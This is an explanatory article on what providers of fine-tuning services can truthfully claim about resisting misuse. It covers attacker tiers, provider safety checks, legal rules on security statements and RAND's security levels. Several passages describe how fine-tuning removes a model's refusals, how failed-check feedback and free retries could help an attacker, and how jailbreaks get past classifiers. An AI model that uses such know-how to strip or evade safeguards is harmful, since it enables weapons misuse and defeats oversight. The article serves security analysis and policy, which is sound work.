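# What a provider can truthfully claim about the security of a fine-tuning API against weak and strong attackers

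## What is a fine-tuning API, and what would an assurance about one say?

A fine-tuning API is a hosted service that lets customers train a company's AI model on their own data without receiving the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. API stands for application programming interface, the means by which one program calls another. Businesses use these services to give a general model a house style or a fixed output format, for example. But AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making weapons, and fine-tuning can weaken or remove those refusals. A provider that sells fine-tuning therefore has to work out what it can truthfully tell the public about how well the service resists misuse by different kinds of attackers.

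### One training job, from upload to enforcement

Most customers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs an input, such as an insurance claim letter, with the output the model should give, such as the letter's category. Google Cloud says a typical dataset has hundreds to thousands of these pairs. Preference tuning instead uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Reinforcement learning fine-tuning can work with a few dozen prompts and a scoring rule, which customers of Google's service can write in Python. The model tries several answers to each prompt, and training pushes it towards those that score well. Because the scoring rule also shapes the model, a provider that claims to screen uploaded data would need to say whether it screens the rule too.

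The customer controls nearly everything until the training file reaches the provider, which then takes control. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models its customers could tune, describes an automatic check of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If the check finds such content above a severity threshold, which Microsoft sets and customers cannot change, the job fails. The customer gets a message naming the categories and is not charged. The check has no separate category for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, which limits its use as support for a broad safety claim.

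Once the insurer's letters pass, training starts on the provider's machines. Microsoft's option for OpenAI's models starts at $1.70 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) and gives the customer fewer settings than it would have on its own machines. Google trains an adapter, a small set of added parameters that works with the original model. An older Google Cloud page lists a few adapter sizes the customer can choose from and states that the tuned model stays in the Google region where the job ran. The customer therefore picks the data and some settings, while the provider keeps the training code and the weights. Google also lets a customer tune a tuned model again, so a test of one job does not show what a series of jobs would produce.

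Before the insurer can use its tuned model (the model that results from its own training job), Microsoft's system simulates conversations with it and measures how often it produces harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is above an acceptable level, the model can't be deployed. OpenAI also runs tests at this stage. In a post on its developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed OpenAI's safety tests, although the same dataset with the same settings had passed them earlier. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this from happening again. The customer apparently had no warning that anything had changed. Someone relying on a provider's account of its checks would also have no warning that the checks might have changed, unless the account was dated.

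Once the model is deployed, filters can screen requests and answers. Microsoft lets customers configure their own content filtering, but those settings don't change the thresholds that apply before deployment. Microsoft also lets ordinary users in the customer's organisation train a model, but only an owner can deploy it. This could stop a rogue employee, but not a malicious owner.

Finally, the provider looks for breaches of its rules and can act against the account holder, who may not be the person using the account. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, resellers and apps with many users have been able since 11 November 2026 to attach an anonymised identifier for each end user to their Gemini requests, so that Google can trace a violation to one person and avoid acting against a whole project. Resellers and app operators decide whether to send the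 identifier. If they don't, Google presumably has to choose between penalising everyone behind the account and penalising no one.

### The attacker as customer

In most computer security the attacker has to break in, but someone who wants to strip the safeguards from a hosted model can open an account and pay. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers by their access. Some slip bad examples into training data, some can read and alter the weights, and some publish a doctored adapter for others to download. The attacker who matters for a fine-tuning API can only upload data and observe the tuned model's outputs.

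Passwords and access controls are little use against such a person, because the provider has authorised every step. The provider has to judge content and conduct instead, across a stream of jobs that are mostly harmless. Our insurer's letters will include accounts of assaults and fatal accidents, and a check for violent content might well reject them. The share of harmless jobs that a check wrongly flags is its false positive rate. A provider could make its service very secure by refusing nearly every job, but few customers could then use it.

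Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes how researchers overrode many of the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its fine-tuning API for just $0.20. They also found that fine-tuning on a popular, benign dataset could make a model less safe, even when nobody intended harm. They concluded that once a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model, its risks resemble those of an open model, which anyone can download and alter. That conclusion is three years old and concerns a model that OpenAI has since retired. Checks added since then may have made misuse much more expensive, but only testing them can show by how much.

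Microsoft has written that it wants to prevent bad actors from deliberately adapting powerful models, and that it took extra steps to evaluate tuned versions of GPT-4 for this reason. There is no reason to doubt this. But Microsoft could have this aim and still fail completely, and the public needs to know how well it succeeded.

### The six parts of an assurance claim

An assurance claim is an evidence-backed statement that a system resists a named harm from named attackers under stated conditions. For a fine-tuning API, the claim has to specify the harm, the attacker's tier, access and budget, the period covered, and the level of confidence.

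The harm should be something a tester can observe, such as a tuned model answering a certain share of a fixed set of dangerous questions. "Unsafe output" is too loose. Access covers which model the attacker can train, which method they can use, and whether the filters stay on afterwards. The budget should count accounts, jobs and days as well as money, because money alone is a poor limit. At Microsoft's lowest price, $1,000 pays for almost 590 million input tokens, and a job that fails the data check costs nothing.

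The period matters because providers change their models and checks, and attackers learn. Confidence covers both the share of attempts that may succeed and how sure the provider is of that share, which people easily confuse.

An attacker tier is a class of attackers defined by skill, money, time, accounts and inside knowledge. The five tiers below are this reference's own working scale, which no standards body has adopted. The dollar figures are round numbers meant to separate very different kinds of attackers.

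| Tier | Who | Means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accidental) | A legitimate customer whose training weakens safeguards without intent | An ordinary training job |
| 1 (known methods) | Someone who can only follow published instructions | One account, about $1,000, a few days |
| 2 (skilled individual) | Someone who can adapt methods to the defence | A few accounts, up to about $30,000, some weeks |
| 3 (organised group) | Several specialists | Many accounts, about $1 million, some months |
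| 4 (state) | An attacker with state backing | May have insiders and strong models of its own |

The Tier 0 customer is an "attacker" only in a loose sense, because they mean no harm. The tier belongs on the scale because the resulting model can be just as unsafe, and because a provider that cannot protect customers from their own accidents has little basis for claiming security against anyone else.

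Here is the kind of sentence that a provider might put on a product page:

> Our fine-tuning service has strong safeguards against misuse.

And here is one with all six parts, in which the figures are purely illustrative:

> We are 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 20 attackers of the kind described below would obtain a tuned model that answers more than a tenth of our fixed set of chemical-weapons questions. These attackers know only published methods, and each has one account, $1,000, at most 20 jobs and five days. The claim covers supervised fine-tuning of Model M with the serving filters on, from 1 January to 30 June 2027.

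The second version is more useful, even though a marketing department would probably dislike the statement that some attackers may succeed. A reader can tell that it doesn't cover cyberattacks, reinforcement learning fine-tuning, or a person with three accounts.

Small edits to the assurance turn it into a different claim. If the attacker has $30,000 and a few accounts instead of $1,000 and one account, and can adapt to the defence, the original evidence no longer supports the claim, because the provider tested against weaker attackers. If the serving filters are off, the claim depends entirely on the checks before and after training. If the period extends to December, the claim also depends on what other people publish in the meantime, since a technique that only specialists know today becomes a Tier 1 technique on the day somebody posts instructions for it. The vague sentence stays the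 same in all of these cases, which is convenient for the provider but tells the reader almost nothing.

### Three tests of honesty

A claim can have all six parts and still be dishonest. Here, a claim is honest if it is true, its omissions do not mislead, and an outsider could find out if it were false.

An accurate claim about a fine-tuning API can still mislead. Suppose a provider checks tuned models only for Microsoft's four categories and advertises, "We test every tuned model for safety before deployment." The sentence is true, but a hospital or a regulator would probably assume, wrongly, that the tests also cover help with biological weapons. Naming the four categories would remove that false impression. Omitting the attacker tier misleads in much the same way. "Our red team failed to break the safeguards" sounds reassuring, but the red team (people whom the provider engages to attack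 its own system) may have had only an afternoon and a list of published methods.

A separate test is whether an outsider could find out that the statement is false, and this may be where practice is hardest to change. "Strong safeguards" fails because no observation would contradict it. Even a precise claim fails if nobody outside the company can try the service under the stated conditions or examine the results. Allowing such checks can conflict with other things that customers reasonably want. Microsoft, for example, promises in its documentation that its pipeline's evaluations do not store training data and that the service keeps only the final verdict, deployable or not deployable. That protects the insurer's privacy, but an auditor who arrived six months later could count the rejections in the log and still not be able to check from it whether they, or the approvals, were right. A provider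 could get round this with a standing set of test jobs that contain no customer data and that an outside body is free to rerun.

A claim passes this test if outsiders could refute it, even if nobody has tried yet. Readers would still be sensible to trust such an untried claim less than one that people have tried and failed to refute.

### Who offers fine-tuning of closed models at the end of 2026

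The services that such a claim could cover are changing. OpenAI, whose API was the subject of the 2023 experiment, is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages. According to its own page, on 7 May 2026 it stopped organisations that had never run fine-tuning from creating jobs, and on 2 July it extended the block to those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

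Tuned models keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. Tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano have already been retired, with OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduling their shutdown for 23 October 2026. Tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are scheduled to shut down on 14 January 2027, so a model trained just before the January cut-off would have little more than a week of ordinary service. OpenAI gives no reason for the wind-down on its page. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* guessed that the company wanted to save money. It would be a mistake to treat the closure as an admission that the service could not be made safe.

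OpenAI's models will remain tunable for a while through Microsoft's cloud. Under Microsoft's retirement schedule as of June 2026, existing customers could train GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the results until October 2027. For everyone else, training on those models was to end in October 2026, when the base models retired. Microsoft also offers reinforcement fine-tuning of the newer GPT-5. In May, it moved this service to "gated" general availability, meaning that it is a finished product but not open to all customers (Microsoft, 2026). This restriction changes the access part of a claim, because an attacker must get past it before uploading anything.

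Google is expanding its fine-tuning service. According to its release notes, supervised fine-tuning became generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite on 19 October 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. In September, Google Cloud had reinforcement learning fine-tuning in preview in its web console, where customers can test a scoring rule on sample prompts before launching a job. Google also released four Gemini 4 models in October and November, but their launch notices do not mention tuning.

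Amazon offers fine-tuning through Bedrock, the part of its cloud business, AWS, that hosts AI models. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed mainly Amazon's own Nova models and Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. The only Anthropic model listed was Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Amazon has also made reinforcement fine-tuning, the more advanced training method, easier to use. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average* (2025) presents it as suitable for everyday developers without deep expertise in machine learning. Changes that help those developers probably help a Tier 1 attacker too.

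With the partial exception of GPT-5, customers are mostly tuning models that are small or at least a generation behind. This affects how much harm a provider has to guard against. Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of causing harm from having the model, and a Claude 3 Haiku with no safeguards left would probably give a competent attacker much less of it than a Gemini 4 with none. A provider that tests its checks on an older model and then opens a stronger one to tuning cannot assume the old claim still holds.

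## What have providers said so far, and what does the law require of such statements?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter protections for models that could be more dangerous. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are for models that might significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints the ASL-3 rules from version 2.2 of the policy. Under one of them, Anthropic has to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently get information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. In an unusually frank footnote, Anthropic adds that fine-tuning probably makes safeguards easy to remove, so "it may be difficult or impossible for these red-teaming tests to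 pass" if the company releases the weights or gives untrusted users unmoderated fine-tuning.

The footnote groups unmoderated fine-tuning with publishing the weights, roughly as Stanford HAI's researchers did in 2023. But its scope depends on the words "unmoderated" and "untrusted". Anthropic doesn't specify how much moderation is enough, so a provider that ran one weak filter over uploaded data could say that the footnote didn't apply to it. Anthropic also declines to fix the test's number of hours, the testers' access or the pass mark, arguing that a principled pass mark depends on other things, such as how quickly the company can respond to an attack. That is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell from the rule whether a given service would pass. Anthropic has since moved to version 3 of the policy, so the footnote is best read as the company's view in May 2025.

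The footnote is a prediction about what attackers would achieve in tests. Most of what providers publish about fine-tuning describes what they do, such as filtering data. They also argue from what the model cannot do, and sometimes state who is excluded, either customers who skip the checks or attackers the defences aren't meant to stop. These kinds of statement need different evidence, because a provider can carry out every check it describes without stopping anyone.

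### What the provider does

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which the company tests a model after training, compared with Microsoft's four. They include threats, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. An outsider can't learn much from some of the definitions. "Advice" is advice that violates OpenAI's policies, and "sensitive" is sensitive data that violates them. Help with a nerve agent would presumably fall under "illicit", which covers instructions for illicit acts, but OpenAI's example is how to shoplift.

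If too many of a model's answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment. It doesn't publish how many questions it asks or how many failures it allows. Suppose the "illicit" category had 100 questions, five of them about weapons, and a model passed if it handled at least 90 safely. A model that answered all five weapons questions and refused everything else would pass. OpenAI may well have designed its tests to avoid this, but readers can't tell from the guide.

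Two other details in the guide would affect how someone tested the checks. First, a customer whose model fails learns which categories it failed in, and OpenAI suggests using this information to guide retraining. This helps dishonest customers as well as honest ones with flawed datasets, so testers who play the attacker should get the same information. Second, one job can produce several usable models, because OpenAI keeps snapshots from the last three passes through the training data. OpenAI says it tests "the resulting model", and a careful claim would specify which of these models it tests.

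Microsoft's two checks are of the same kind. The company says it tests tuned models with the same approach it uses for the base models, but according to its preview documentation, the tests of tuned models cover only its four categories. Microsoft also doesn't charge for a training run if the tuned model fails the safety test, so even an attacker whose file passes the data check can fail that test repeatedly without spending any of the budget.

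Anthropic's description is much shorter. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) has only two sentences on its fine-tuning protections in about 100 pages. The company filters the data for harmfulness and runs automated tests on the models, "aiming to ensure harmlessness features are not degraded". "Aiming" is accurate, since the sentence states a purpose and no result. The report doesn't include the categories, the pass marks or the share of jobs that fail.

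*Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) groups data filtering, tests of the tuned model and moderation during use as existing "point-wise" approaches, citing OpenAI and Microsoft for the tests. It warns that a determined attacker's data and tuned model may both look harmless to such checks. If this is right, a provider could truthfully report that every model it serves has passed, but the report would mostly be informative about customers who weren't trying to evade the checks.

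OpenAI makes the broadest statement of this kind in *Safety checks*, where it says it runs safety checks on all its fine-tuned models. This claim has the merit that one unchecked model would make it false. But the same page also describes a more demanding system for GPT-5, which a hurried reader could easily assume protects fine-tuned models too. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. OpenAI can also block an individual user whose biology or chemistry activity looks risky.

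OpenAI presents this system as being for GPT-5 and later models, but its supervised fine-tuning guide offers only GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions of it. The page therefore gives no reason to think that the biology checks cover a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Even if they did, closing an organisation's access after seven days would be too late to support a claim about a Tier 1 attacker, who has only a few days. That claim would have to rest on the earlier errors and the blocks on individual users. Those blocks depend partly on the customer, because OpenAI recommends but doesn't require that apps send an identifier for each end user, and it leaves the app's operator to stop a blocked user from opening another account.

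Google and Amazon make clear promises about tuning, but not about safeguards against misuse. Google's *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a training exercise for developers, offers better consistency, quality and efficiency on the customer's task. Google Cloud also excludes supervised fine-tuning from the performance targets in its service-level agreements, the contracts in which a cloud company typically promises that a service will be available for a stated share of the time. That exclusion doesn't concern misuse, but it shows that a provider can state exactly what it isn't promising. Amazon's 2025 launch post for reinforcement fine-tuning gave an average accuracy gain of 66% in its title, while none of the safety statements above includes a figure for how well the safeguards work.

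Providers can also remove their descriptions of practice. OpenAI's *Model optimization* says the company is moving its fine-tuning guides into legacy documentation. Tuned models will still exist after the guides leave the main documentation, so a customer who relied on the 13 categories would be wise to keep a dated copy.

### What the model cannot do

Anthropic says so little about its ASL-2 protections because it doesn't think these models are capable enough to create much catastrophic risk. In the February report's chapter on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic says the models contribute little risk "even if fully accessible" to attackers.

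This kind of argument is powerful for a fine-tuning API. If a model couldn't help an attacker much even without its safeguards, it matters much less whether a customer can remove them. The attacker's tier matters less too, because even a state that spent heavily on removing the safeguards would still have a weak model.

The evidence includes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring biological weapons. The control group could use the internet but not Claude, while the others had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25%. Participants with Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable ASL-2 model, scored 42%, or 1.7 times as high, and those with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or about 2.5 times as high. Anthropic had set its ASL-3 threshold at 2.8 times, but it put Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution.

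So "cannot" would be too strong for Sonnet 4, which apparently did help. Even at the top of its margin of error of 11 percentage points, its score was only about 2.1 times the control group's, well short of the threshold. The gap was smaller on one long virology task, where the highest score that Anthropic reports for an ASL-2 model was 0.76, from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the ASL-3 threshold was 0.8.

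The trial's use of a model without safeguards is helpful, since removing safeguards is one thing a malicious customer would try to do. But fine-tuning can also teach a model new things. Anthropic gives the derivatives in its inventory the same safety level as the models they come from. If it treats customers' tuned models the same way, it assumes that no customer can add enough specialist knowledge to move a model up a level. That may well be true of most customers, who probably don't have such data. It is less obviously true of a well-funded group with its own scientists, although such a group also needs the model's help less. To rely on this assumption, a provider would have to test the model after skilled people had tried to tune it for the dangerous task.

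The argument looks fairly safe for Claude 3 Haiku, the Anthropic model that outsiders could tune through Amazon in July 2026. It is more than a year older than Sonnet 4, and Anthropic describes its older ASL-2 models as less capable than Sonnet 4, so the margin is probably wide. But the argument in this chapter covers only chemical and biological weapons, not fraud or cyberattacks.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. Two fairly detailed accounts of it, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), mention no change to the passage on fine-tuning. This is weak evidence that the passage stayed the same, since the report has 186 pages and fine-tuning was a minor topic in February. The Next Web does report one change to the surrounding chapter, where Anthropic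 now rates the chemical and biological risk its models posed in February as low, up from its original rating of "very low".

### What attackers achieved in tests

None of these providers' statements reports how attackers fared against the checks on a fine-tuning API. Anthropic has published something close to this for a different safeguard, the classifiers that screen requests and answers on its ASL-3 models. These classifiers, which are also AI models, block information that would help someone make a biological weapon.

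Anthropic pays outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards on many questions. Participants try to get useful answers to eight harmful biology questions, and a new universal jailbreak earns up to $45,000. According to the February report, an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. They and other outside testers had found jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent.

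Anthropic had also forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. As of February 2026, it knew of none that had appeared since the programme began. It counts a jailbreak as "publicly known" if a person could readily find it with an internet search, which is very close to the definition of a Tier 1 attacker.

This forecast comes much nearer to an assurance claim than anything the providers have written about fine-tuning, because it includes a harm that a tester can observe, a recognisable kind of attacker and a rate. Someone who kept finding working jailbreaks on public websites could show that it was wrong. But it doesn't limit how long the attacker searches or how many accounts they use, and it gives no level of confidence, only "we expect". Participants also have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, so the public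 mostly has to rely on Anthropic's summary of what they found.

None of this evidence applies to tuned models, because participants in the programme could only write prompts, while a fine-tuning customer can change the model itself. The classifiers might still catch a tuned model's answers if the provider kept them on, but someone would have to test that combination. A company that used results from a jailbreak programme to advertise its fine-tuning service would be making the kind of accurate but misleading claim described in the previous section.

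### Who is excluded

In the February report, Anthropic says it switches off its fine-tuning checks for "a very limited number of use cases". It negotiates these case by case and considers only especially low-risk uses "that involve company personnel". Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing these exceptions, since few readers would have guessed they existed. But the wording leaves unclear how many there are and whether the personnel are Anthropic's or the customer's.

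Anthropic is more exact about exemptions from its ASL-3 classifiers. One large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also have them. Anthropic also offers a version without required classifiers to US government users with security clearances, with no fixed limit on their number. Since November 2025 it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individuals rather than to the whole organisation. If it can count these exemptions, it can presumably count the fine-tuning ones. A claim about the service should then either cover the exempt customers or explicitly exclude them. Otherwise "we filter the data", though true of most jobs, would be false for the exempt ones, where a failure would be hardest to notice.

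A provider can also exclude some attackers from its security claims. Anthropic does this clearly for theft of model weights, excluding sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers. The same exclusion would not make it true that a fine-tuning API is secure against everyone else, because a criminal group that could not steal the weights might easily open an account.

### The blanks

The table shows which of the six parts of an assurance claim (harm, attacker, access, budget, period and confidence) each of the main statements covers. A part counts as covered even if the provider has only partly addressed it.

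| Statement | Kind | Parts at least partly filled | Parts left blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025: red-teaming tests may be impossible to pass with unmoderated fine-tuning | What attackers would achieve in tests | Harm, attacker ("untrusted users"), access | Budget, period, confidence |
| Anthropic, February 2026: filters data and tests tuned models | What the provider does | Access | Harm, attacker, budget, period, confidence |
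| Anthropic, February 2026: ASL-2 models add little risk even if fully accessible | What the model cannot do | Harm, attacker, access | Budget, period, confidence |
| Anthropic, February 2026: switches checks off in a few cases | Who is excluded | Access | Harm, attacker, budget, period, confidence |
| OpenAI: tests tuned models in 13 categories | What the provider does | Harm, access | Attacker, budget, period, confidence |
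| OpenAI: runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models | What the provider does | Access | Harm, attacker, budget, period, confidence |
| Microsoft: checks data and tuned models in four categories | What the provider does | Harm, access | Attacker, budget, period, confidence |

Budget, confidence and period are blank in every row. Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to giving a period, because the company expects to publish a new report every three to six months. Only Anthropic's statements mention an attacker. Even there, "untrusted users" could mean anyone from an amateur to an intelligence agency, and readers must infer the attacker in the capability argument from its chapter, which is about individuals and small groups with limited resources.

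A page that describes a check can leave these parts out without being dishonest. Most of these pages are meant to help customers get a training job approved, and a developer whose model has just failed in the "hate" category doesn't need a paragraph about state attackers. Problems arise when someone, such as a salesperson or a customer filling in a risk assessment, treats the description as a promise of security. How far the provider is responsible for that depends partly on the law.

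### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage it. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The catastrophes covered are single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, for example after a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

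The ban doesn't apply to statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A provider that tested its service properly and turned out to be wrong could rely on this exemption, but it would be much harder for one that claimed to resist skilled attackers without ever hiring any to test it. The ban doesn't cover a false claim about hate speech from tuned models, and it may not cover claims about small or old models that fall below the computing threshold. Anthropic says that its Risk Reports use "catastrophic risk" in the plain sense and that it deals with SB 53 in separate documents. That distinction probably wouldn't protect a misleading Risk Report, because the ban isn't limited to official filings.

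The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to set a security goal for their most capable models. The goal must specify which threat actors the company's security measures are meant to protect against, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. Signatories therefore have to state the attacker part of an assurance claim, but only for theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release, and a paying fine-tuning customer has authorised access. The Code covers fine-tuning attacks under a separate measure, which requires safeguards that are robust enough under adversarial pressure but doesn't require a list of attackers. The EU's AI Office also receives fuller documents than the public does, so a company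 could name the attackers to the regulator without publishing them.

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a provider that advertised first and tested later could violate the Act even if the tests supported its claim.

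The Commission's case against Zoom, the video-calling company, shows how this applies to security claims. Zoom had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption". End-to-end encryption means only the participants in a conversation can read it, but the Commission alleged in 2020 that Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings and used weaker encryption than it had promised. Zoom settled without admitting the allegations. The final 2021 order imposed no fine but banned Zoom from misrepresenting its security and required regular outside assessments.

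"End-to-end" has a technical meaning that an expert can check, whereas "strong safeguards" is loose enough that a provider could defend it as ordinary sales talk. This gives companies an unfortunate reason to stay vague, since a regulator can prove a precise claim false. The rule on omissions gives them a reason to be specific, at least when a provider advertises a test without disclosing that the test never covered weapons.

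## How do existing security levels tie a claim to an attacker?

A provider that wants to say which attackers its fine-tuning API resists can borrow from work on other systems. The closest model is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND on how an AI company could protect its weights from theft. The report sorts attackers into five categories and defines five security levels by which of them a system would probably stop. For example, a company that claims Security Level 3 (SL3) is claiming that it would probably stop a professional criminal gang. Anthropic makes much the same kind of claim when it excludes state-backed attackers from those its ASL-3 security is meant to stop.

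RAND calls its categories operational capacities (OCs) and gives each one a rough size.

| Category | People and expertise | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
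| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources and less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access (an insider has access) |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, spying, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
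| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The categories describe single operations, so the same group can fall into more than one. A capable hacking group counts as OC2 when it goes after a low-priority target and as OC3 when it makes a serious effort. A company that resists OC2 could therefore still lose its weights to that group if the group made a serious effort to steal them. RAND also puts insiders in the same category as criminal syndicates, although the two have little in common, because a company would have to invest about as much to stop either.

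### How scores become levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, which are ways of getting closer to the weights, such as exploiting unpatched software, bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, RAND scored the feasibility of each vector from 1 to 5 for each category of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance that a single attacker from the category would succeed, 2 means 20–40%, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80%. RAND assumed that the target is an average tech company with only widely available protections, plus any particular defence that the vector consists of beating.

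RAND then assigns the measures against each vector to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1. Bribery scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so protection against bribery starts at SL3. Military takeover scores 2 for OC5 and 1 for everyone else, so only SL5 includes protection against it. In addition to using the scores, RAND consulted the experts about how the measures interact and where a system needs a second layer in case the first one fails.

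Of the 38 vectors, 10 score above 1 for OC1, 15 for OC2, 29 for OC3, 37 for OC4 and all 38 for OC5. By this crude measure, the step from a lone professional (OC2) to a gang or insider (OC3) is the biggest, larger than the step from criminals to states. (RAND's text counts eight vectors that probably only states could use, but its table has nine.)

The cut-off allows some attacks to succeed. Suppose each attacker has a 20% chance of succeeding with some vector, the most that a score of 1 allows. If ten attackers try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. RAND acknowledges that many attempts raise the overall chance, but each of its scores describes a single operation. A score also isn't the probability that the weights are stolen, since a thief usually needs several vectors in sequence.

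An attack on a fine-tuning API may take fewer steps, and many more people can try it. The earlier example claim, that fewer than 1 in 20 attackers would succeed, would be true if each attacker had a 4% chance of success. But if 50 attackers tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 87%. A provider should make clear that such a claim applies to each attacker, not to all of them together.

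### How sure RAND is

RAND acknowledges that the scores are rough. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, and most commented on only a minority of the vectors, so RAND describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not as averages. It disregarded expert views that evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that an attack was infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state categories. They also agreed that the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks was very uncertain.

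RAND thinks its scores may well be too low. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of public cases would miss most of them. RAND also warns against judging states by the cost of an attack, because an intelligence agency that has built a tool can reuse it for very little money. A dollar figure is therefore a poor way to describe a state attacker, though it is reasonable for an amateur.

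The definitions become more cautious at higher levels. A system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateur attempts, and one at SL4 can likely thwart "most" standard state operations. SL5 requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". RAND doesn't attach a percentage to "likely", so a company that claims one of these levels specifies the attacker quite precisely but says little about how confident it is.

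RAND defines each level by its result, but offers its list of measures for reaching that level as a rough minimum, not a standard. A company could therefore adopt every measure for SL3 and still lose its weights to a gang. RAND's lists reduce this risk by including tests that get tougher with each level. SL2 requires outside reviews, while SL3 requires an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The same principle would suit tests of a fine-tuning API, since a test with a small budget can't support a claim about a well-funded attacker.

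### Two extensions from 2026

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied RAND's five attacker categories to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. These are harder to protect because a researcher can give one away in a short conversation. With the help of 20 experts, the team listed 44 attack vectors. Six were new, including leaks by former employees and conversations designed to draw out what someone knows. The team also asked the experts how feasible each attack was and how well defences could limit it. Comparing the answers helped them find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

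The five levels from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a company would probably need to protect a given insight from a given attacker, but leave the company to decide whether the insight is worth the effort. They say that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. The claim "We are at level 4" is therefore incomplete until the company says what it is protecting.

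In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) started turning RAND's top level, SL5, into detailed requirements for defending against RAND's OC5 attacker, which has 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their preliminary draft, version 0.1, adds to an existing US government catalogue of security controls and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware. The company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, and physical limits on data flow would stop anyone from copying the weights out quickly, even if other defences failed.

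A public fine-tuning API probably couldn't run on such a network, because customers couldn't upload anything to it directly. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a company that is close to fully automating its AI research and would get more value from using its models internally than from selling access. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 buildings for running trained models, but their limited connectivity and fixed software would also be awkward for a service that lets strangers change the model.

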